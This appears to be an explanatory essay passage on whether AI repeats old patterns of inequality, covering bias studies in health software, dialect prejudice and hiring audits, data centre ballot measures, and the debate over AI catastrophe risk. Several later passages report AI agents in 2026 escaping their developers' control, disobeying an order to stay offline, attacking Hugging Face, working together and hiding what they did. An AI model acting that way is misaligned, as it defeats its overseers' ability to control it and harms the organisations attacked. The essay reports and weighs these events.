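The critics have a good case against the exact poverty figure, which was extrapolated from a survey to the whole country, but a weaker one against the claim that M-Pesa helped. The service could leave poor people better off even if the company collected a fee on every transfer. In a 2014 study, Jack and Suri found that when a household suffered a setback such as illness, spending fell by about 7 per cent among people without M-Pesa and hardly at all among users, who received more money from relatives and friends. When they ran a similar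 comparison on households surveyed before the service existed, they found no such effect.

Fingerprint checks have also helped poor Indians. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a scheme in Andhra Pradesh that paid public works wages and pensions through cards linked to fingerprints. In the randomly chosen areas that got the scheme first, workers were paid faster and officials stole less. The same researchers found no fall in theft in Jharkhand, where people had to prove their identity with a fingerprint to collect subsidised food. The check gave officials there another reason to turn people away, and those who had not linked a national identity number to their ration account, nearly a quarter of the total, lost about 10 per cent of their benefits.

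### Data centres and who pays for them

AI also needs buildings, electricity and water, and people who live near a data centre often don't profit from it. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict data centres. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which Political Wire based on a CNBC count. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B (2026), a news organisation that covers black communities, reports that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

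The complaint that data centres raise household bills has some support. In PJM, the electricity market that serves 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, the independent monitor found that existing and expected data centres accounted for more than $9 billion of the cost of reserving power supply for one year, and utilities pass such costs on to households. But a large new customer can also lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that prices had tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. Which effect is larger depends on how much spare capacity a region has and on whether regulators make data centres pay for the lines and power stations they need.

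Data centres can bring a town substantial tax revenue but relatively few permanent jobs, so residents may reasonably disagree about whether one is worth having. The votes don't measure national opinion, because people are more likely to force a ballot where opposition is already strong. But they did let residents refuse a project before it affected them, which Robodebt's targets could not do. That power is limited because customers across a region share the cost of its grid, so a town that turns a data centre away may still help to pay for one in the next county.

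## Are AI harms the old pattern again, or something new?

Many social scientists place AI in the same history as lending maps, pass books and power looms. Their continuity claim is that AI harms are the same kind of harm, by the same mechanisms, as those of earlier technologies. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. Earlier technologies widened existing gaps by known routes: design choices, records of past treatment, unequal ownership and feedback.
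2. Developers train AI systems on data from unequal societies, and the companies and governments that own the systems have much the same power and motives as the owners of earlier technologies.
3. Therefore AI will widen existing gaps by the same routes, unless institutions change.

The first premise is true of many technologies, but not all. American pay became more equal in the 1940s while employers kept buying machines, and M-Pesa probably helped poor Kenyans, so the conclusion can describe only a tendency. The words "unless institutions change" also make the claim hard to refute, because whenever an AI system narrows a gap, defenders of the claim can credit some institutional change. It is easier to test whether particular AI systems repeat old inequalities, and how much has to change before they stop.

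### The books behind the claim

Three American scholars did much to make the claim widely known. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble described searching Google for "black girls" around 2010 and finding pornography at the top of the results. She argued that a search engine funded by advertising will favour profitable pages, so outsiders can end up defining a group that has little money or influence. Google later changed the results, but it keeps its ranking formula secret, so Noble could not show exactly why pornography had ranked so high.

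In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied three systems that American authorities used on poor people. One of them, in the county around Pittsburgh, scores calls to a child-abuse hotline using public records of jail, benefits and mental health treatment. A family that pays for a private therapist leaves no such record, so the score draws on more evidence against poor parents than against rich ones. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that the score alone would have produced a wider racial gap in investigations than staff did when they could overrule it. Katherine Rittenhouse, working with two of the tool's designers, found that racial gaps narrowed after the county introduced it. These findings can both be true, because Cheng compared staff who used the software with the software alone, while Rittenhouse compared them with staff who had no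 software.

In *Race After Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin named the pattern the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. She argued that new technologies can reproduce old inequities while seeming more objective than the openly discriminatory systems before them. One of her examples is a 2016 online beauty contest judged by software. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white, and only one had dark skin.

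All three authors chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their books explain how a system can reproduce an inequality but can't show how often this happens or how hard it is to prevent. Two experiments give better evidence on those points.

### A health program that predicted the wrong thing

Many American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complicated illnesses for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large teaching hospital, using records of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

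The software gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3 per cent. The researchers also had test results and diagnoses, so they could check how ill patients with the same score were. At the cutoff, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those the software selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what the share would have been if a given score had meant the same degree of illness for everyone. They swapped healthier white patients above the cutoff for sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5 per cent.

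The bias arose because the software used each patient's predicted cost for the following year as a proxy for medical need. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they found it harder to get care. The predictions therefore understated black patients' needs relative to white patients', and checking their accuracy would not have revealed the problem. In a commentary, Benjamin objected to the phrase "cost less" because she thought it more accurate to say that the health system valued these patients less.

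The researchers then trained new versions on the same records, changing only what the program predicted. When it predicted chronic conditions instead of cost, the black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1 to 26.7 per cent. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. A version that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the gap in illness between black and white patients with the same score by 84 per cent. The fix worked because the records already contained the necessary information about illness. Credit scores are harder to repair, because a thin credit file lacks the information the lender needs.

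This case supports the second premise of the continuity claim, since past unequal treatment entered the data and then influenced who got care next. It fits the conclusion less well, because changing the prediction target removed most of the bias without a new law or a new owner. But the black patients still had worse access to care, and a better score could do little about that.

### Prejudice against a dialect

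Language models have no single target that a developer can replace, because they learn from an enormous body of text. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested what such models had learned about people who speak African American English. Linguists had long played listeners recordings in two dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. Hofmann's team gave written text in two dialects to 12 versions of five language models, the newest of which was GPT-4, and had the models judge the speakers.

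One set of texts consisted of 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. The researchers put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to possible next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". They then did the same with the translation. "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" became "I am so happy", for example, and nothing in the prompt mentioned race. For each word, they averaged this quantity over all the pairs:

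*log (probability after the African American version ÷ probability after the standard version)*

A positive average means the model associates the word more with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 2 per cent after the African American English version and 1 per cent after the other, the value for that pair would be log 2, or about 0.69.

The most strongly associated words included "dirty", "lazy" and "stupid". They resembled the stereotypes Americans reported to psychologists in 1933 more than those reported in later surveys. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about African Americans directly, its top words were all favourable, including "brilliant" and "intelligent".

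African American English also affected simulated decisions. The models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. In invented murder cases, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent for speakers of standard English.

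These percentages show an association that tests of what a model says openly about race would miss, though they do not predict real verdicts, since no court would sentence anyone on the basis of a tweet. Hofmann and colleagues also checked whether the models marked down any dialect or any nonstandard grammar, and found that this could not adequately explain the results. Larger models were better at understanding African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers. Training with human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people rate highly, improved what GPT-3.5 said about African Americans but had no clear effect on its response to the dialect.

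The training material is probably part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research that found African American English in only 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training collections, because filters remove so much of it. Reward models, the programs that score answers during training, also tend to give the dialect lower scores. This is the records route again, but the filters are also a design choice.

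### What tests of newer models show

Models have changed a great deal since GPT-4, and the results on hiring have changed too. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and wrote pairs of applicants identical except for a typically black or typically white name. Each model had to decide, yes or no, whether the applicant should get a phone interview. Economists have used the same method on human employers. In the largest such experiment, at 108 big American companies, applicants with white names were 1.6 percentage points more likely to hear back than those with black names.

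The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later rounds of training first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality. The evidence for a trend across generations is thin, because only one of the models dates from 2023. Many of the models were also small and cheap, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. Still, the direction of the bias changed within about a year, while similar kinds of companies owned the models and trained them on similar kinds of text. The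 continuity claim gave no reason to expect that change. A tool that favours black applicants or women also discriminates, and an employer who relies on it would treat individual applicants unfairly.

Other audits found less consistent results. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that a model's response to a name depended on the résumé. One version of Claude rated a well-qualified résumé higher with a black, Hispanic or white name than with no name, while a version of ChatGPT rated an underqualified résumé higher only with a black name. An employer can't rely on an average across models to know how its own system treats applicants. Courts have begun to examine such systems too. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against black applicants, women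 and older workers.

The prejudice against dialect seems to have lasted longer. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked three models released in 2024 to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American versions worse, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together, as a recruiter's software might be when it ranks candidates. Training the models further to score both versions equally narrowed the gap on some traits, but less reliably in side-by-side comparisons. Side-by-side comparison did not consistently widen the gap in other versions of one of the models, and nobody has yet published a comparable test of the most capable models of late 2026.

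Developers may have fixed the bias that people knew to look for. Economists have sent out matched résumés with black and white names for more than twenty years, so a developer who wants to avoid embarrassment will test names early, but fewer people think to test grammar. If that explanation is right, old inequalities will last longest in AI systems where nobody has measured them.

### When algorithms do better than people

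A biased program may still be better than the people it replaces. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail in New York City, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to jail the defendant until trial. State law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. The researchers trained a program on hundreds of thousands of past cases to predict that risk from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age.

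Nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have returned to court, so the researchers could not simply compare the program's choices with the judges'. They relied on two facts: cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the program choose which of them to jail, until it had jailed as many people as a stricter judge would. Because these defendants had all been released, the researchers knew who had missed a court date.

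By their estimate, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no more missed dates. It could also have jailed a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did while keeping most of the gain. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked as the riskiest 1 per cent, and most of those released did not return to court.

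These are simulations, and real judges do not have to follow a program. Starting in 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score, but the economist Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that judges soon returned to their old habits. The result also depends on predicting failure to appear, which is a fairly good target because courts record it themselves. A program that predicted new arrests would partly predict where the police patrol.

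Sendhil Mullainathan has argued that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He worked on the bail and health studies, and on the first well-known experiment with black and white names on résumés. That experiment showed that employers discriminated but gave nobody a way to stop them, whereas the health researchers helped improve the software. His argument is the best one against expecting AI to widen every gap, but it assumes that outsiders can get the data. Obermeyer's team had the scores and the medical records, but the Dutch parents could not see why the tax office had picked them.

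### The case for a break with the past

The dispute so far is about systems that sort people, but researchers who think AI breaks with the past are mostly concerned with systems that act. Many current AI systems are agents, which choose and carry out the steps toward a goal that a user gives them. A tomato harvester cut plants where its driver steered it, and Robodebt's program did the same division every time. Neither pursued a goal by means its owner had not foreseen or helped to design its successor.

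The contrast is not absolute. Factories have long used machine tools to make machine tools, and trading software buys and sells shares without anyone approving each order. But agents combine these abilities across many kinds of work, and their developers can't always predict or restrain what they do. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control, and some of OpenAI's attacked other organisations' computer systems.

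Harm without a culprit is not new, as Young's story of the homeless tenant shows. But the landlords and planners in that story were not looking for ways around the rules meant to restrain them, as an AI agent might be. In the earlier cases, a person or institution could also stop the technology. The Australian government, for example, could end Robodebt once it admitted that the debts were unlawful. If an AI agent can evade the people running it, even an owner who wants to stop the harm may be unable to.

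The pace of progress is another part of the case. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon doubled every four months on METR's original graph, which is eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's November update, which added far longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent,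 but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

AI progress is less impressive on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, as Newsroom America also reports, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills are closer to what a system would need to direct research by itself.

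AI already contributes heavily to its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), a sceptical account, cites Anthropic's statement in May that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company adopted. It also summarises a study in which METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they would previously have done in two, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

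Speed alone doesn't necessarily make AI a new kind of technology. But even if AI widens gaps only in the ways earlier technologies did, speed would make the harm worse, because institutions that protect workers, such as Britain's unions, took decades to grow.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known case that AI is not a break with the past is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that its effects will depend on institutions, as those of earlier technologies did. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

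In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. A laboratory may improve its models every few months, but a hospital still has to buy the product, test it, train its staff and change how they work. They therefore expect the large economic and social effects to take decades. On this view, METR's graph measures the fastest stage and gives little information about the slower ones. They also expect AI's drawbacks to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and give inequality as their example. So they accept much of the continuity claim, but do not share its emphasis on race and power.

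Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised parts of the essay in response to events. In September 2026, they wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are building and testing a model, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They now want developers to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in methods of controlling those agents.

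They kept their view that AI develops gradually enough for people to respond. The agents had misbehaved while they were still far from able to do serious harm, they had hidden it badly, and the public reacted fiercely. This is evidence for their view. But people learn only about the misbehaviour they detect, so these incidents are weaker evidence of what more capable agents might hide.

The revision also shows where the two sides might agree. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture he gave in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a note that September, he argued that nothing of the kind was close, because people would still have to do the work between tasks that nobody can specify exactly. He added that human control could break down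 in a fully closed loop, with no people in it, and that such a loop would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing a developer uses. The best-known advocate of treating AI as normal has thus named a condition under which it would stop being normal. The two sides still disagree about how likely that is, and how soon it could happen.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the original essay, makes a different objection. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but holds that AI may still change human life more than any technology before it. A slow arrival would not rule that out, since electricity took decades to spread and was still unlike anything before it.

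The continuity claim combines two predictions, one about who AI will harm and one about how, and either could be right without the other. The health software harmed a familiar group in a familiar way. The résumé tests suggest that developers can change who loses, sometimes without meaning to. An agent that acts against its owner's wishes would cause harm in a new way, but its victims may still come from the groups that earlier technologies harmed. Suppose such an agent disabled a bank's payment system for a week, which no tomato harvester or credit score could have done. Customers with savings at another bank would be inconvenienced, but those with one account and no savings might be unable to buy food.

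## Why do critics object to putting catastrophe first?

AI safety researchers and people who study poverty have argued with each other for years, though both would worry about an AI agent that disabled a bank. Some of the sharpest objections to putting catastrophe first come from scholars who documented how AI harms people with little power.

Timnit Gebru is one of the best-known critics. In 2020 she co-led Google's ethical-AI team and refused a demand to take her name off a paper about language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned, as Time reports. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", was published in 2021. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors described a language model as a program that pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. They warned about the models' financial cost, environmental impact and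 tendency to promote racism, and their argument did not involve machines escaping human control. Gebru blames the racism on the training text, saying that the internet mostly represents the views of dominant groups (Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026)).

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it. One of its questions, quoted in New Lines Magazine, was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support, but the paper's authors protested that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing. In May the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed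 it, and critics replied in newspapers and journals for months.

The dispute revived in September 2026, soon after the public learned that OpenAI's escaped agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". His post has passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on companies to slow AI progress together, and the leaders of rival companies also asked for more government oversight.

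Critics object that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms, help companies profit, reflect a narrow idea of whose lives matter, and rest on weak evidence.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

The distraction argument has three premises:

1. AI already does serious harm, mostly to people with little power.
2. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, so warnings of catastrophe use up some of what would otherwise go to that harm.
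3. A catastrophe is not likely enough, or not close enough, to justify the loss.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case at length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. They complained that companies had met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made unenforceable voluntary commitments that hinted at theoretical dangers. They also accused company laboratories of publishing poor research that steers regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

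In a recent paper, the ethicist Nancy Jecker and her co-authors argued that technology leaders and celebrities dominate the world's discussion of AI with predictions of distant disaster, and that reporters who invite those predictions do the public a disservice (University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*). Noema's essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* names mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse as more pressing problems, and adds that work on them would also reduce the longer-term danger.

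A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute reproduces, gave two objections that do not assume attention is limited. First, if governments believe that AI will be all-powerful, they will race to build it, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, talk of doomsday lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate the conversation. President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2026 fits the first objection. He said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But Trump was impressed by AI's power and has resisted the warnings about it, so the speech is better evidence that hype encourages a race than that warnings do.

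Researchers can measure whether warnings about catastrophe have reduced attention to present harms. Even if they have, that alone would not show that anyone made a mistake. When a hospital moves nurses from routine care to prepare for an epidemic, its ordinary patients get worse care, but whether the decision is right depends partly on how likely the epidemic is. Someone who thinks runaway agents are the greater danger could likewise call a hearing on biased hiring software a distraction, because it uses time that lawmakers could have spent on the agents.

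So the third premise matters most, though critics usually write the least about it. Bender and Hanna defended it by arguing that language models cannot reason, so a rogue machine is a fantasy. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is more moderate in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). He accepts that AI poses many real risks, and he defended Coxon against personal attacks, but he thinks constant talk of extinction has made matters worse.

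### Do companies profit from talk of doom?

Companies rarely warn the public that their products might kill their customers, so when AI companies do, people look for a reason. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The British writer Richard Seymour applies the word to AI companies in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Investors may conclude that a machine that could end the human race is worth an enormous share of society's money.

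Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru says that Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. On the right, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of using gloomy claims to promote its models and capture its regulators, according to a guest on TPT's discussion programme.

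The science writer Philip Ball offers a subtler version in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that journalists assume the people who build a technology must know best what it will do, so the industry sets the terms of debate, but he does not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told a BBC interviewer that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the interviewer could only express shock. Ball thinks the public has learned to respond like this through years of stories about brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding.

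The blogger Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for many years, replied in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He gave three kinds of evidence that the warnings are sincere:

- People outside the companies share the fear. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Some 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.
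- Some people gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have become his.
- The warnings are older than the companies. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he worried that a race between developers would crowd out safety.

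The survey is weak evidence about the true odds, because skill at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting, and the question combined extinction with other outcomes. But it is good evidence against the motive argument, which is about why people hold the belief. Alexander's other examples are more mixed. He lists Hinton among the experts with no tie to a big company, although Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning in 2023 to speak more freely.

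Some company leaders have instead played down the risk of extinction. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, considered debates about human extinction a distraction. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on AI, is not worried either, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. If a financial interest discredits warnings, it must also discredit reassurances. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* complains that some campaigners outside the companies make their living from AI panic, but some critics also make their living from criticising AI.

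Alexander concludes that the stories about corporate motives are all "clearly false". His evidence does rule out a conspiracy of people who privately think AI is harmless. According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon even says that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of hype. Ball's claim that the industry imposed the story on everyone else also fits badly with his own chronology, which starts with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

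But Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, so his argument does not depend on a conspiracy. He points out that their belief gives each company a reason to keep building, which is that less careful people will develop the technology if conscientious people don't. A sincere fear can therefore justify a race, and it can also attract investors. In Young's account of structural injustice, too, people with ordinary motives can together produce a result that none of them intended.

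Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds depends on what a given rule would do, not on who is sincere. Expensive licences can keep small rivals out of a market, whereas a ban on the most advanced systems would hit the leading companies hardest. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) recounts that Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards on September 29. Gebru's complaint about self-regulation applies much better to those standards than to the binding laws that some of the same executives have asked for.

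### Whose humanity counts?

Another objection concerns the people who first worried that AI could cause human extinction. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced much of AI safety to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, and extropians are an early branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world, and cosmists hope that humans and machines will spread through space. Rationalists, in this sense, belong to an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. Effective altruists look for where money and effort do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

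Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They cite the movements' interest in IQ and in creating minds superior to ours. They also say people in these movements see two possible futures, a utopia with superintelligent machines or an apocalypse caused by them. On their account, fear of the apocalypse has made these people keener to build such machines first. Ruby Thelot, writing for the Social Science Research Council, likewise sees AI optimists and pessimists as believers in the same coming event.

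Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, take the criticism further by drawing on Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and philosopher. Wynter argued that modern Western thought defined the human being as one type of person, the white man of the propertied class, whom she called "Man". Everyone else counted as less than fully human, which helped Europeans justify slavery and colonial rule. Wynter thought that this definition still determines whose well-being people have in mind when they speak of the well-being of humanity.

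Silva and Oduro argue that AI research calls a threat to everyone a catastrophe but calls harm to black people a bias. In their view, this wording makes a choice about whose suffering is urgent look like a neutral measurement of how large the harm is. They quote Hinton, who told an interviewer that machines much smarter than people are "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They also note that most frontier safety frameworks, the rules developers publish about dangers in their most capable models, have no trigger for racial discrimination.

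Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made a similar point. Low-paid workers, disabled people and people in countries exposed to climate disaster already face threats to their existence. She said that waiting for a danger that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that these other threats "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person" (Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*).

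A historical link to eugenics can't show that the warnings of catastrophe are false. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also did early work on fingerprints and correlation. Fingerprints still identify people, and researchers who measure racial bias in software use statistical methods that descend from his. Many people who now fear a catastrophe also have no connection with the TESCREAL movements. Hinton and Bengio, for example, began to worry only after decades of ordinary research.

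Extinction would also spare no group. More than three-quarters of the people alive today live in Asia and Africa, so most of the victims would be people Wynter's "Man" leaves out. It would be odd to call preventing their deaths a concern of privileged Westerners, even if privileged Westerners raised it first.

But this reply covers only extinction. Existential risk also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and somebody has to decide what those prospects are. If a few people owned machines that did all the work, they might consider it a triumph while everyone else considered it a disaster. The European conquest of the Americas destroyed whole societies, but humanity survived, so a definition of catastrophe that covers only threats to the whole species would exclude it. Silva and Oduro argue more convincingly when they ask who defines a catastrophe than when they trace the definition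 to eugenics. Even a fair definition would not settle how to weigh a present harm against one that may never happen.

### Is the evidence too weak?

Present harms have victims, court records and statistics, while nobody has observed a takeover by machines. Mohamed El Louadi, a professor of management in Tunis, based his case on this contrast in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025). He divided AI risks into observable ones, such as lost jobs, bias and concentrated power, and speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. He argued that governments should attend to the observable ones because they can study and act on those risks.

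El Louadi disputed an argument that dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". Bostrom and others added that the resulting superintelligence might have aims lethal to humans. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that researchers had observed "exactly zero instances" of such an explosion. He added that people had made every major advance in AI design, and that experiments in self-improvement had stalled after a cycle or two. He thought that sixty years without an explosion should make a rational person more sceptical.

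How much more sceptical depends on whether the theory predicted an explosion by now. Let *p* be the probability someone first gave to the theory, and *d* the chance that, if the theory were true, the explosion would already have happened. After seeing no explosion, the person should believe the theory with this probability:

*p × (1 − d) ÷ [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]*

Suppose *p* is 50 per cent. If *d* is 90 per cent, the probability falls to about 9 per cent, but if *d* is 10 per cent, it falls only to about 47 per cent. Good's argument was about machines that could do the work of expert engineers, and no such machine existed for nearly all of those sixty years. The low value of *d* is therefore the reasonable one, and the long wait should barely lower the probability. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* that the case for concern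 "isn't about imminence".

El Louadi's two main graphs are also weaker than they look. One shows AI progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth of computing power and a formula that assumes smooth progress, not from measured results, so it could not have shown one. The other shows yearly gains on a test called MMLU shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains had to shrink as the best models approached that limit.

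Much of El Louadi's argument is now out of date. El Louadi found no sign of AI systems acting strategically on their own. But the agents that hacked Hugging Face had disobeyed an instruction to stay off the internet, worked together and tried to conceal what they had done, and Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also reached outside networks during tests. El Louadi also wrote that people controlled every step of AI research. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models led 1 per cent of the company's own AI research tasks in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. People still direct most of the work, so this isn't yet an intelligence explosion, but it is the kind of early sign that El Louadi said was missing.

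Bender and Hanna's premise that language models lack the ability to reason has held up less well. They compared the models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers to questions. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than 700 papers by one of its models, with solutions to hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Philosophers can still debate whether the model understands its proofs, but a toy that gives random answers could not have produced them. The claim that AI is too weak to cause a catastrophe is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk.

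Seymour is doubtful for a different reason. He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as wanting something, but they then slip into treating that want as a real cause, one that could produce further goals such as staying switched on. His warning about careless language is fair, but it is less reassuring about safety, because a system can do damage whether or not it wants anything. If describing an agent as trying to escape correctly predicts that it will get past its restraints, the risk is real even if the agent has no goals.

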